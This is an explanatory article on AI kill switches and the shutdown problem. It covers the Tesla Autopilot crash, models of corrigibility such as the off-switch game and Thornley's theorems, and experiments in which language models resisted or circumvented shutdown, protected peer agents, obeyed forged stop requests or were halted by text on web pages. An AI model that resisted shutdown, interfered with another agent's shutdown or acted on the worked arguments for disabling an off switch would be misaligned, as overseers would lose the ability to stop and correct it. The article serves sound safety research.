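On May 7, 2016, a Tesla drove under a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car had a stop control, its brake pedal. NTSB investigators tested the brakes afterwards and found that they worked, but that nobody had applied them before or during the collision.

The driver was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

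Tesla had a safeguard against this that worked somewhat like a dead man's switch. If the car did not detect the driver's hands for long enough, it displayed a warning, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and finally stopped in its lane. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence. On this trip, the car displayed seven warnings and sounded six chimes but never the louder one, presumably because the driver touched the wheel each time. As with the pedal in the Waterfall train, his touch on the wheel did not show whether he was paying attention.

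Autopilot gave no alert because it did not detect the lorry, but an alert might have come too late anyway. Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision* reports that Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, cited research in which drivers took three to 17 seconds to regain control after an alert. At the Tesla's set speed of 74 mph, a car travels about 330 feet in three seconds and more than 1,800 feet in 17.

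The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it blames on overreliance on automation. It says Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods. According to Wang and colleagues, he had posted videos praising Autopilot and had got into the habit of relying on it over months in which it worked as expected.

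The driver's crash while using Autopilot shows that a person may fail to use a stop control, in this case the brake pedal, even when it is familiar, working and within reach. However, he relied too much on Autopilot, not on the brake pedal, and one crash cannot show how common such failures are.

In September 2016 Tesla changed Autopilot so that its steering would switch off after three warnings and stay unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. This gave drivers a reason to pay attention before the next warning.

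### When brakes let you go faster

Companies that sell kill switches say the switches let customers use more AI. Raj Rajamani, the chief executive of JetStream Security, told Help Net Security that companies hold back on AI largely because they cannot stop one runaway system without affecting others. He said that his product "reduces our customers' anxiety". But customers could be just as reassured by a switch that doesn't work, until they needed to use it.

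George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, described security as both "the accelerant and the safety net" for adopting technology and compared his company's kill switch to an airbag, Cybernews reports. But an airbag inflates without anyone deciding to use it, so it is more like an automatic limit than a button. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga compared the switch to a brake. He agreed that brakes let people go faster, but said that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" and that a company also has to prove afterwards what the agent did.

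How much faster a company can safely go depends on how often someone uses the switch in time. Suppose a fault runs for *T* minutes if nobody stops it and *t* minutes if somebody does, and that staff successfully stop a share *q* of faults. If the damage is proportional to both the running time and the amount of work, the company can increase the work by this factor without raising its expected losses:

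*T / (qt + (1 − q)T)*

The table assumes that a fault runs for eight hours if nobody stops it and five minutes if somebody does.

| Share of faults stopped in time | How much work the company can run for the same expected loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96 times as much |
| 99% | 49 times as much |
| 90% | 9 times as much |
| 50% | twice as much |
| 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands | 1.2 times as much |

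If *q* is the probability that the switch is used and works when needed, the switch can justify at most 1 / (1 − *q*) times as much work as would be justified without it, however quickly it acts. For example, a switch that fails or goes unused one time in ten can justify at most ten times as much work.

The comparison with brakes holds as long as the company stays within this limit. Suppose the company runs 50 times as much work as before, assuming that every stop will succeed and that its losses will fall by about half. If staff stop only 90% of faults in time, its losses will instead rise to more than five times what they were before it bought the switch.

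A company may give an agent new powers as well as more work. If it lets the invoice agent change suppliers' bank details, the kill switch may still stop only the payments. The formula also does not apply to single-step destructive actions, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

### Who takes the blame

After a failure, it is easy to blame the person in charge of the kill switch. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly blame someone for an accident when that person had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, but the ethnography organisation EPIC's summary of the work explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

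Suppose a company makes an accounts clerk responsible for stopping its invoice agent. While she is reading the agent's latest report, it deletes the accounts database in nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS. The company can truthfully say that a trained employee had a working stop button and did not press it. But she had no realistic chance of preventing the deletion, while whoever gave the agent permission to delete the database could have.

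A company that can blame the clerk also has less reason to restrict what an agent can access. Those restrictions would address the underlying problem, but they cost much more than naming someone to hold a button.

Some people who fail to press stop still deserve blame. The clerk would deserve some of it if she had received a clear alert, known she was allowed to stop the agent and ignored the alert for an hour. Wang and colleagues argue that when a failure depends on what a person could see, stop or undo, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the system. The NTSB similarly cited both Autopilot's design and the two drivers in the Tesla crash.

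Records should show both when the alert reached the clerk and when she pressed the button, so that such cases are easier to judge fairly. Without both times, nobody can tell whether she hesitated for ten minutes or received the alert ten minutes late.

### Matching trust to what the switch can do

Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its dependability justifies. A company could encourage calibrated trust in a kill switch by showing users what the switch covers, reporting how long it takes to stop the system, and letting them try it.

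The invoice agent's stop screen could list everything the button will stop, including the agent's process, the midnight payment run and the bank login. It could also warn that the button will not recall the 14 payment orders that have already reached the bank.

When the company measures how long a stop takes, it should include the time taken to notice the trouble, and it should report its slowest result as well as the average. If 19 tests take five seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is about 35 seconds, and someone who sees only that figure won't know that a stop might take ten minutes.

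Testing the switch can reveal problems that a description leaves out. The Meta director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails might have learned from a harmless trial that she could not stop it from her phone. A single user can run such a test in a minute or two, and companies can also run formal drills.

Testing a kill switch can mislead people if the result is ambiguous. In Meier and colleagues' experiment, every round ended eventually, so people whose keys did nothing could easily believe they had ended it themselves. A test is clearer in the middle of a long task, when the agent would not otherwise stop.

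The evidence for these three measures is mostly indirect. The Berlin shuttle study, for example, did not measure whether testing the emergency button made riders' trust more accurate. The main argument for showing coverage and stopping times is that nobody can calculate how much autonomy a switch justifies without knowing both. Klusowski and colleagues found that participants became more confident when a choice really improved their odds but generally not otherwise, which is somewhat encouraging. People may judge a kill switch just as sensibly if they have the facts, although an AI agent is much harder to understand than a lottery.

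There is better evidence for returning control to the operator from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that this can prevent complacency. The company could have its clerk process every twentieth invoice by hand. This would lose about 5% of the time the agent saves, but it would keep her in practice at spotting invoices that look wrong.

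## Whether an AI system would have reason to let itself be switched off

A kill switch has to work when someone presses it, but a capable AI agent might tamper with it if that helped with its task. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with mathematical models of idealised agents. They want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for them.

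Nate Soares and colleagues first defined corrigibility in 2015, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks their definition into four parts. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops. Most of the work below deals only with attempts to turn the system off.

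### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it cannot finish a task once it is off. Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, stresses that this requires no survival instinct, since even a system otherwise indifferent to its own existence has to stay on to do its job.

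Suppose an agent scores a point for each invoice it pays and has 100 left, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts on them. Its expected score is 90. If it could disable the off switch in the time it takes to pay one invoice, it would score 99. An agent that chose whatever gave the most points would disable the switch, and it would do the same if it scored points for writing reports or selling shoes.

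The argument applies only to systems that can foresee a shutdown and interfere with it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that can do neither. He also notes that words such as "want" and "know" can be shorthand for how a system acts, so the argument does not depend on the system having a mind.

It also assumes that the system chooses actions for their later effects, and that none of its other goals outweighs the benefit of staying on. Thorstad points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. If the invoice agent lost 20 points for tampering with the button, it would score 79 by tampering and 90 by leaving the button alone.

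Some researchers have tried to show that most trained systems would avoid shutdown. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider a system in a situation unlike any it met in training. They assume that training determines the system's rewards only for situations it has visited. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the system can keep returning to gives another set, under which a patient enough system would stay on. If there are nine such states, at most one set of rewards in ten favours shutdown.

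This argument works only if every set of rewards that fits the training is equally likely. Thorstad finds that implausible because today's models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of a system's values reveals little about how the actual system will behave.

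### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a system a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the invoice agent is considering an unusual payment. There is a 60% chance that the payment is worth +10 to the company and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

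| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Let a perfectly informed human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than paying immediately, because the human would allow a good payment and block a bad one. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the switch working even though it thinks the payment is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and that it does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

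The agent has reason to wait for the human's decision only if that decision depends on whether the action is good. If a coin toss decided whether the payment went ahead, waiting would be worth 1, and the agent would do better to pay at once.

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the payment is good or bad, then:

*value of deferring = 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p*

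With a 10% human error rate, deferring is worth 5. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as paying at once. Above 40%, the agent does better by bypassing the human. In general, an agent that thinks an action is probably good should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad.

| Agent's probability that the payment is good | Gain from asking a perfectly informed human | Error rate at which the agent stops deferring |
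|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 0 | Any error at all |

A system that is certain its action is good gains nothing by letting a human decide whether to switch it off, and sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

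The calculation treats both kinds of mistake alike, but they affect the agent differently. If the reviewer blocks a share *c* of bad payments and a share *b* of good ones, deferring is worth 4*c* − 6*b* more than paying at once. If the reviewer blocks no good payments and only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, deferring still gains about 0.5, so the agent has reason to wait unless the delay loses more than that. But if the reviewer blocks every bad payment and 70% of the good ones, deferring loses 0.2. In this model, an overcautious reviewer can give the agent more reason to evade control than a careless one, although a careless one prevents little harm.

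### When the system is wrong about what people want

The agent's reason to defer shrinks as it learns. If it becomes 99% sure about payments of this kind, it will tolerate an error rate of only 1% instead of 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve:

*gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × C*

Here μ is the value the robot expects and σ² measures its uncertainty. The human's sensitivity, *s*, is how much her chance of approving rises, on average, with each extra unit of true value. *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the uncertainty approaches zero, so does the first term, leaving at most the loss from mistaken corrections.

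An agent can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose it is 99% sure a payment is good when the true probability is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent estimates that paying at once is worth 9.8 and asking the human first is worth 9.4, so it pays without asking. In fact, paying at once is worth 2 and asking is worth 5.5. The agent's overconfidence removes its reason to accept correction, even though overconfident systems are the ones that most need it.

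*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues for a shutdown mechanism that still works even if programmers have made large errors in the rest of the system. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The mechanism would be a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Ideally, people could rigorously verify its code. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

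A system that doubted everything would be of little use, so designers cannot rely on that to make it accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. A designer has to give the system roughly as much doubt as the evidence warrants, which is difficult when nobody can write down exactly what people want.

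The game also treats the human as the robot's only source of information. Suppose the invoice agent can instead check a supplier database that is right 95% of the time. Using the database is worth 5.5, while asking a human who is right 90% of the time is worth 5. If the agent had to choose between them, it would do better to disable the switch, consult the database and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

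Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tested how the result depends on the way a system learns. In 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 imperfect choices by a human and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. When it kept only a best estimate of the human's preferences, it never deferred. With three methods that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty, it sometimes deferred, even though two of them were rough approximations. The researchers accept that the guarantees weaken if the human and the system disagree about the facts. For example, an agent that mistakenly believes a supplier is genuine may bypass a human who knows it is not, even if both want the same thing for the company.

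### How interruptions can teach a system the wrong lesson

Because interruptions change its rewards, a system trained by reinforcement learning may come to avoid them without reasoning about its off switch. Such a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 10 for fetching a box from the yard and 6 for sorting one indoors. On half its trips to the yard, the operator stops it at the door because of rain and sends it back with no reward. If the robot averages its rewards from all yard trips, it gets 5 and learns to stay indoors. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but she has taught it to avoid the place where she interrupts it. Perez notes that a learner can also come to seek interruptions, which might happen here if the operator sent the robot back to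 a job with a higher reward.

In their 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treated an interruption as temporarily forcing the learner to behave differently. Off-policy learning methods can ignore this forced behaviour because they value each situation by the best action the learner knows there, even if it took a different one. When the operator turns the robot back at the door, the robot still values being there by what it could earn if it went on, so the yard remains worth 10.

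According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that off-policy methods can learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often interruptions happen. The limits matter because if an operator always turned a robot back from a yard, for example, the robot would never learn the value of going there.

The result concerns how interruptions affect learning. It does not show that a system that already understands its off switch would leave it alone, or that pressing the switch would stop the harm. A robot that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to keep the switch working, so it might break it by accident. It may also start jobs that are dangerous to leave half-finished.

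### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement matters because developers might choose useful agents over safe ones if they could not have both.

In his basic case the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 20% if the agent leaves the button alone, 5% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that an agent which prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one which prefers a press will try to cause it. Even a slight preference is enough if tampering costs nothing. The proof relies on six conditions:

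- the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which others are available;
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better;
- shifting probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
- it plans ahead by predicting what it would choose later;
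- it does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

An agent that was exactly indifferent between running and stopping would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often prefer one or the other. An agent needs to notice small differences to do its job well, such as the difference between paying 99 invoices and 100, so it would value running and stopping exactly equally only by coincidence. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust an agent's goals to make it indifferent. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, their method at best made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

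Thornley's third theorem is that agents patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will give up more. Suppose an agent earns one unit a day and could cut its chance of being shut down tonight from 20% to 5%. If it values each day at 90% of the day before, all its future work is worth 9 units, and it would give up as much as 1.35 units to tamper with the button. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, its future work is worth 99 units, and it would give up almost 15. Long projects need patient agents, so the agents that companies most want to leave unattended may have the strongest reason to interfere.

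People can be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley briefly reviewed the conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate and whose violation would clearly help keep the agent shutdownable.

Thorstad objects that the basic case leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may still drop it when its owner says so. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, so the agent may expect a worse result from continuing. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it will care whether it tampered with the button after being asked to stop, so the last condition fails.

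The theorems alone do not make resistance likely. But Thorstad's alternative works only if the agent cares about people's wishes or takes their warnings seriously, and a fault in training could remove that concern while also giving the agent a harmful goal. This would be a common-cause failure, since the same fault would make the switch necessary and stop it from working. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The likelihood of resistance therefore depends largely on whether training tends to fail slightly or completely, which the theorems do not settle.

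### An agent that does not mind how long it runs

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would rather pay 100 invoices than 90 in a two-hour run, and 250 rather than 200 in a five-hour run. But it would have no preference between any two-hour run and any five-hour run, so it would have no reason to spend effort prolonging its run.

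Under Thornley's proposal, an agent has no preference between stopping now and running for another hour, and improving the longer run does not give it one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer to keep running if it could process one extra invoice in that hour.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Stepping on a button makes the game longer. The researchers used a reward that pays less when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length, so the agent learns to vary them. They then scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when it reaches every possible length equally often:

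*neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)*

*P(l)* is the probability that the game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it reaches each half the time, about 0.47 if it reaches the longer one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always reaches the longer one. The researchers also measured usefulness, the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length. According to Thorstad, their agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

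Training an agent to prolong its run half the time is meant to remove any preference for the longer run, so that the agent has no reason to give anything up for it. In practice, interfering with a stop usually takes at least some effort away from the task.

Thorstad's main criticism is that this makes agents less productive. Suppose an agent could collect one coin in a short game and nine in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect nine, while a perfectly neutral agent would average five. The neutral agent would still get the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares it only with the best result for games of the same length. Adding coins to the long game would increase the loss without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss matters most when the agent should decide how long to work. If the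 owner sets the hours, as with an agent that pays invoices overnight, the loss may be small.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses the opposite approach, making shutdown the system's main goal. People would make that goal hard to reach and give the system a second goal to pursue meanwhile, or promise to shut it down once it had done a reasonable job. If the system were more powerful than expected, it would use its power to switch itself off. But *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful. Such an agent might also misbehave to get somebody to press the button, which is one reason Thornley's definition rules out causing a press as well as preventing one.

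### Putting the stop command above every other goal

Another approach is to reward obedience more than any task. Suppose an agent scores one point per invoice and 1,000 for obeying a stop order. If the order comes when 1,200 invoices are left, the agent scores more by ignoring it and finishing them. Any fixed reward fails when the job is large enough. An infinite reward fails too, because adding ten invoices or a hundred to infinity gives the same total, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

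Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking the two goals instead of adding them together. The agent first compares its options on whether they follow the current instruction to stop or continue. It considers the task only when options tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. No number of invoices can then outweigh an instruction to stop, but the agent can still tell good work from bad.

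The top goal has to depend on what the person has asked for. If the system learned from examples that left this out, it would learn whichever preference was more common and always favour being off, or always being on. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest designing the ranking into the system and letting it learn only the preferences about the task. They do not specify how to build such a system.

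Ranking one goal absolutely above all others can go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. A system that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think the stop command largely avoids this problem because its requirements are clear. Their argument is convincing for a command somebody has already given. But if the system also had to maximise its chance of obeying future commands, avoiding even a one-in-a-million risk of missing one would take priority over any amount of work, and the system might never start.

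An agent that always obeys a shutdown command will obey it even when stopping is dangerous. Benavoli and colleagues accept that its surroundings must be able to handle the halt. A qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off, but where no such person is available, something else has to bring the system to a safe state. If an AI system ran a chemical plant's cooling pumps, separate equipment would have to keep them running after a halt.

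*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the ranking by placing several safety goals above the task, including keeping the shutdown switch working. It proves that, in a one-step model, the best policy for such an agent is to submit its proposed action for approval whenever it can. It also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, since a perfectly obedient agent can serve a thief or stop when stopping causes harm, and an agent that ignores its shutdown switch may happen to do good.

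Deciding to obey a stop command is also different from shutting down. *Human Control* (2023) models the two as separate events, and counts a system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too.

### What the models tell us about language-model agents

Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and rewards for completing tasks. They do not give it a written list of values to maximise, and it is not obvious that the resulting agent has stable goals of the kind these theoretical models assume.

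Thornley's theorems assume that people can model the agent as if it had beliefs and consistent preferences, but not that it has a stated goal. A language model might disable its shutdown button or leave it alone depending on how a task is worded. The theorems would not apply to a model that behaved this inconsistently, but it would still be unsafe.

Training may make agents more like the ones in the theorems. Developers want agents that keep working towards a result for hours or days, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. An agent that reliably works around obstacles may also work around an attempt to stop it, even if nobody gave it a goal of staying on.

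Language models also have an advantage over the robot in the off-switch game, since people can tell them in words why they should stop. Thorstad supports giving them ample experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training. That seems worthwhile, but the off-switch game suggests that how a model handles its own uncertainty matters too. Benavoli and colleagues argue that common training methods handle uncertainty badly. Raters usually have to choose one of two answers even when neither is better overall, for example when one is kinder and the other more accurate. Their choices then look inconsistent, and a system that keeps only one estimate of what people want may treat the inconsistency as human error and have less reason to defer.

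None of this theory gives the probability that a particular agent will let someone stop it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) point out in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that it provides no way to measure corrigibility in a specific language-model agent. Some models have circumvented shutdown in experiments to finish a task, but a theorem about idealised agents cannot show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

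For anyone running agents now, the theory is most useful as a reason not to depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez argues that where nobody can ensure, through controls inside the agent, that it will stop, regulation should require advance limits on what it can do and outside controls that work without its help.

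## What experiments show about AI models told to shut down

Researchers have told AI models to shut down and counted how often they comply. They have tested single models in the middle of a task and groups of agents in which one faces shutdown. Others have tested whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is doing harm. The results range from almost complete compliance to almost none, so a compliance rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

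### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

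Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67%, but telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

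Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the instructions had been ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and it was not clear enough which mattered more. Thorstad reports that three models, not including Grok 4, stopped resisting when the DeepMind team also explained how to comply. They did not resist even when the team told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

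A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supports the DeepMind team. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini with an instruction to allow shutdown placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original experiment. With wording based on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

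Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, but o4-mini, a model from another company, resisted in nearly a quarter of the original runs despite an explicit instruction. BlueDot also notes that resistance in the original experiment was higher when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is inconvenient for operators, who would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

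Ambiguous instructions probably explain much of the resistance in this experiment. However, an operator cannot be sure before an emergency that the wording will work. Grok 4 resisted two times in three even when given the seemingly clear instruction "Comply even if it interferes with your task."

### Newer models interrupted during coding work

The maths problems were a single artificial task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of work. They took recordings of agents doing software tasks, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a shutdown request in each of six wordings, and noted how the model responded. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' work with coding agents. Across the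 seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

The models could check a digital signature to see whether a shutdown request came from their trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller set of tests on the two benchmarks without the signature check. In some of the Terminal-Bench tasks, they planted a forged shutdown request in a file or query result, which an agent should ignore because anyone could have written it.

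| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Obeyed a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
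| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, models tended either to ignore genuine shutdown requests or to obey forged ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the forged requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all of both. When Fable 5 could verify requests, it obeyed every genuine one on this benchmark, which suggests that it had ignored some earlier mostly because it doubted where they came from. But the signature check may not account for the whole difference, because the tests without it also used only one interruption point per task and left out a reminder about verification.

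This experiment and the maths experiment measured different things, so the much lower rates here don't show that models have become more likely to comply. Nor does the contrast between Grok 4, the most resistant model in the maths experiment, and Grok 4.6, which was among the most compliant in this one. Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded once the request had arrived. They acknowledge that a model which dissuaded its operator from asking would count as fully compliant. They also blocked the models' commands, so a reply agreeing to stop does not show that a running agent would have stayed off.

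In the tests without the signature check, 77% of the failures to comply involved an agent that continued its task without saying that it would delay or refuse. An operator who looked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the failures.

### When another agent faces shutdown

Companies increasingly use AI agents to supervise other agents, so it also matters whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested this with 17 models in September 2026. Financial Express reports that agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

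The agents had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, and the researchers had asked them only to explore their surroundings. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on a report by the German news site Golem.de, the rate depended heavily on the conditions:

- it rose when more agents were present and when the shutdown seemed more final;
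- it fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, or when the setting presented shutdown as routine;
- an explicit ban on interfering reduced it but did not eliminate it;
- an unrelated task brought it almost to zero, but it rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

Neither news report describes the control runs, so the comparison is hard to interpret. If the control agents worked alone, the difference would show the effect of another agent's presence. If they instead saw an ordinary program being shut down, it would show the effect of threatening another AI system. The 38.3% is also an average over 17 models, which may have behaved very differently from one another.

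Most deployed agents have work to do, so the near-zero rate with an unrelated task may be more typical of them than 38.3%. But if a company relied on one agent to shut down others as part of its job, that agent would be closer to the case in which the rate rose again.

An earlier paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino et al., 2026), found similar behaviour. Models learned only that they had previously dealt with another model, and nobody asked them to protect it, but they acted to preserve it at rates of up to 99% when it had been cooperative. Mentioning another model can also change how a model treats its own shutdown. In a four-model experiment described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, it raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Not all the models behaved this way, and the researchers described one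 of the patterns as full compliance.

### Halting a harmful agent with words on a web page

The owner of a website under attack from an AI agent can't end the agent's process or withdraw its model. But the agent reads the site's pages, so the owner could put a message there telling it to stop. Lee and colleagues built the KILLBENCH benchmark to measure how often this works.

The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful prompts, covering tasks such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for security weaknesses. The agents ran on four mainstream models and a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 with its safety training removed. The second page each agent visited contained one of four stop signals. Models sometimes refuse a harmful task before they reach the signal, so the researchers calculated how many of the remaining runs stopped at the signal before doing harm.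 They also tested the signals on GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 legitimate tasks.

| Signal on the page | Harmful runs halted, average over all set-ups | Legitimate tasks completed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a message refined by automated trials | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Hand-written command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

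The averages combine widely different halt rates. AutoGuard halted 98% of these runs for Grok 4.3 when the agent could also process images. Across all four signals, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Google's Gemma 4 only 8.9%. Site owners would not normally know which model a visiting agent uses, so they could not tell which rate applied.

An attacker can also remove the model's safety training or instruct the agent to ignore stop signals on web pages. Such instructions lowered AutoGuard's average success rate to 16.4% and the hand-written command's to 7.7%. With safety training removed, AutoGuard still halted 39.5% of runs, but the legal notice halted almost none. Lee and colleagues think the notice works only on models that have learned to respect the law.

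In practice the success rates would probably be lower, because KILLBENCH ensures that the agent sees the signal. A real agent might never open the page, or might leave the signal out of what it passes to the model. If a signal halts 47% of the agents that see it, but only 60% see it, it would halt about 28% of all agents. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary by chance.

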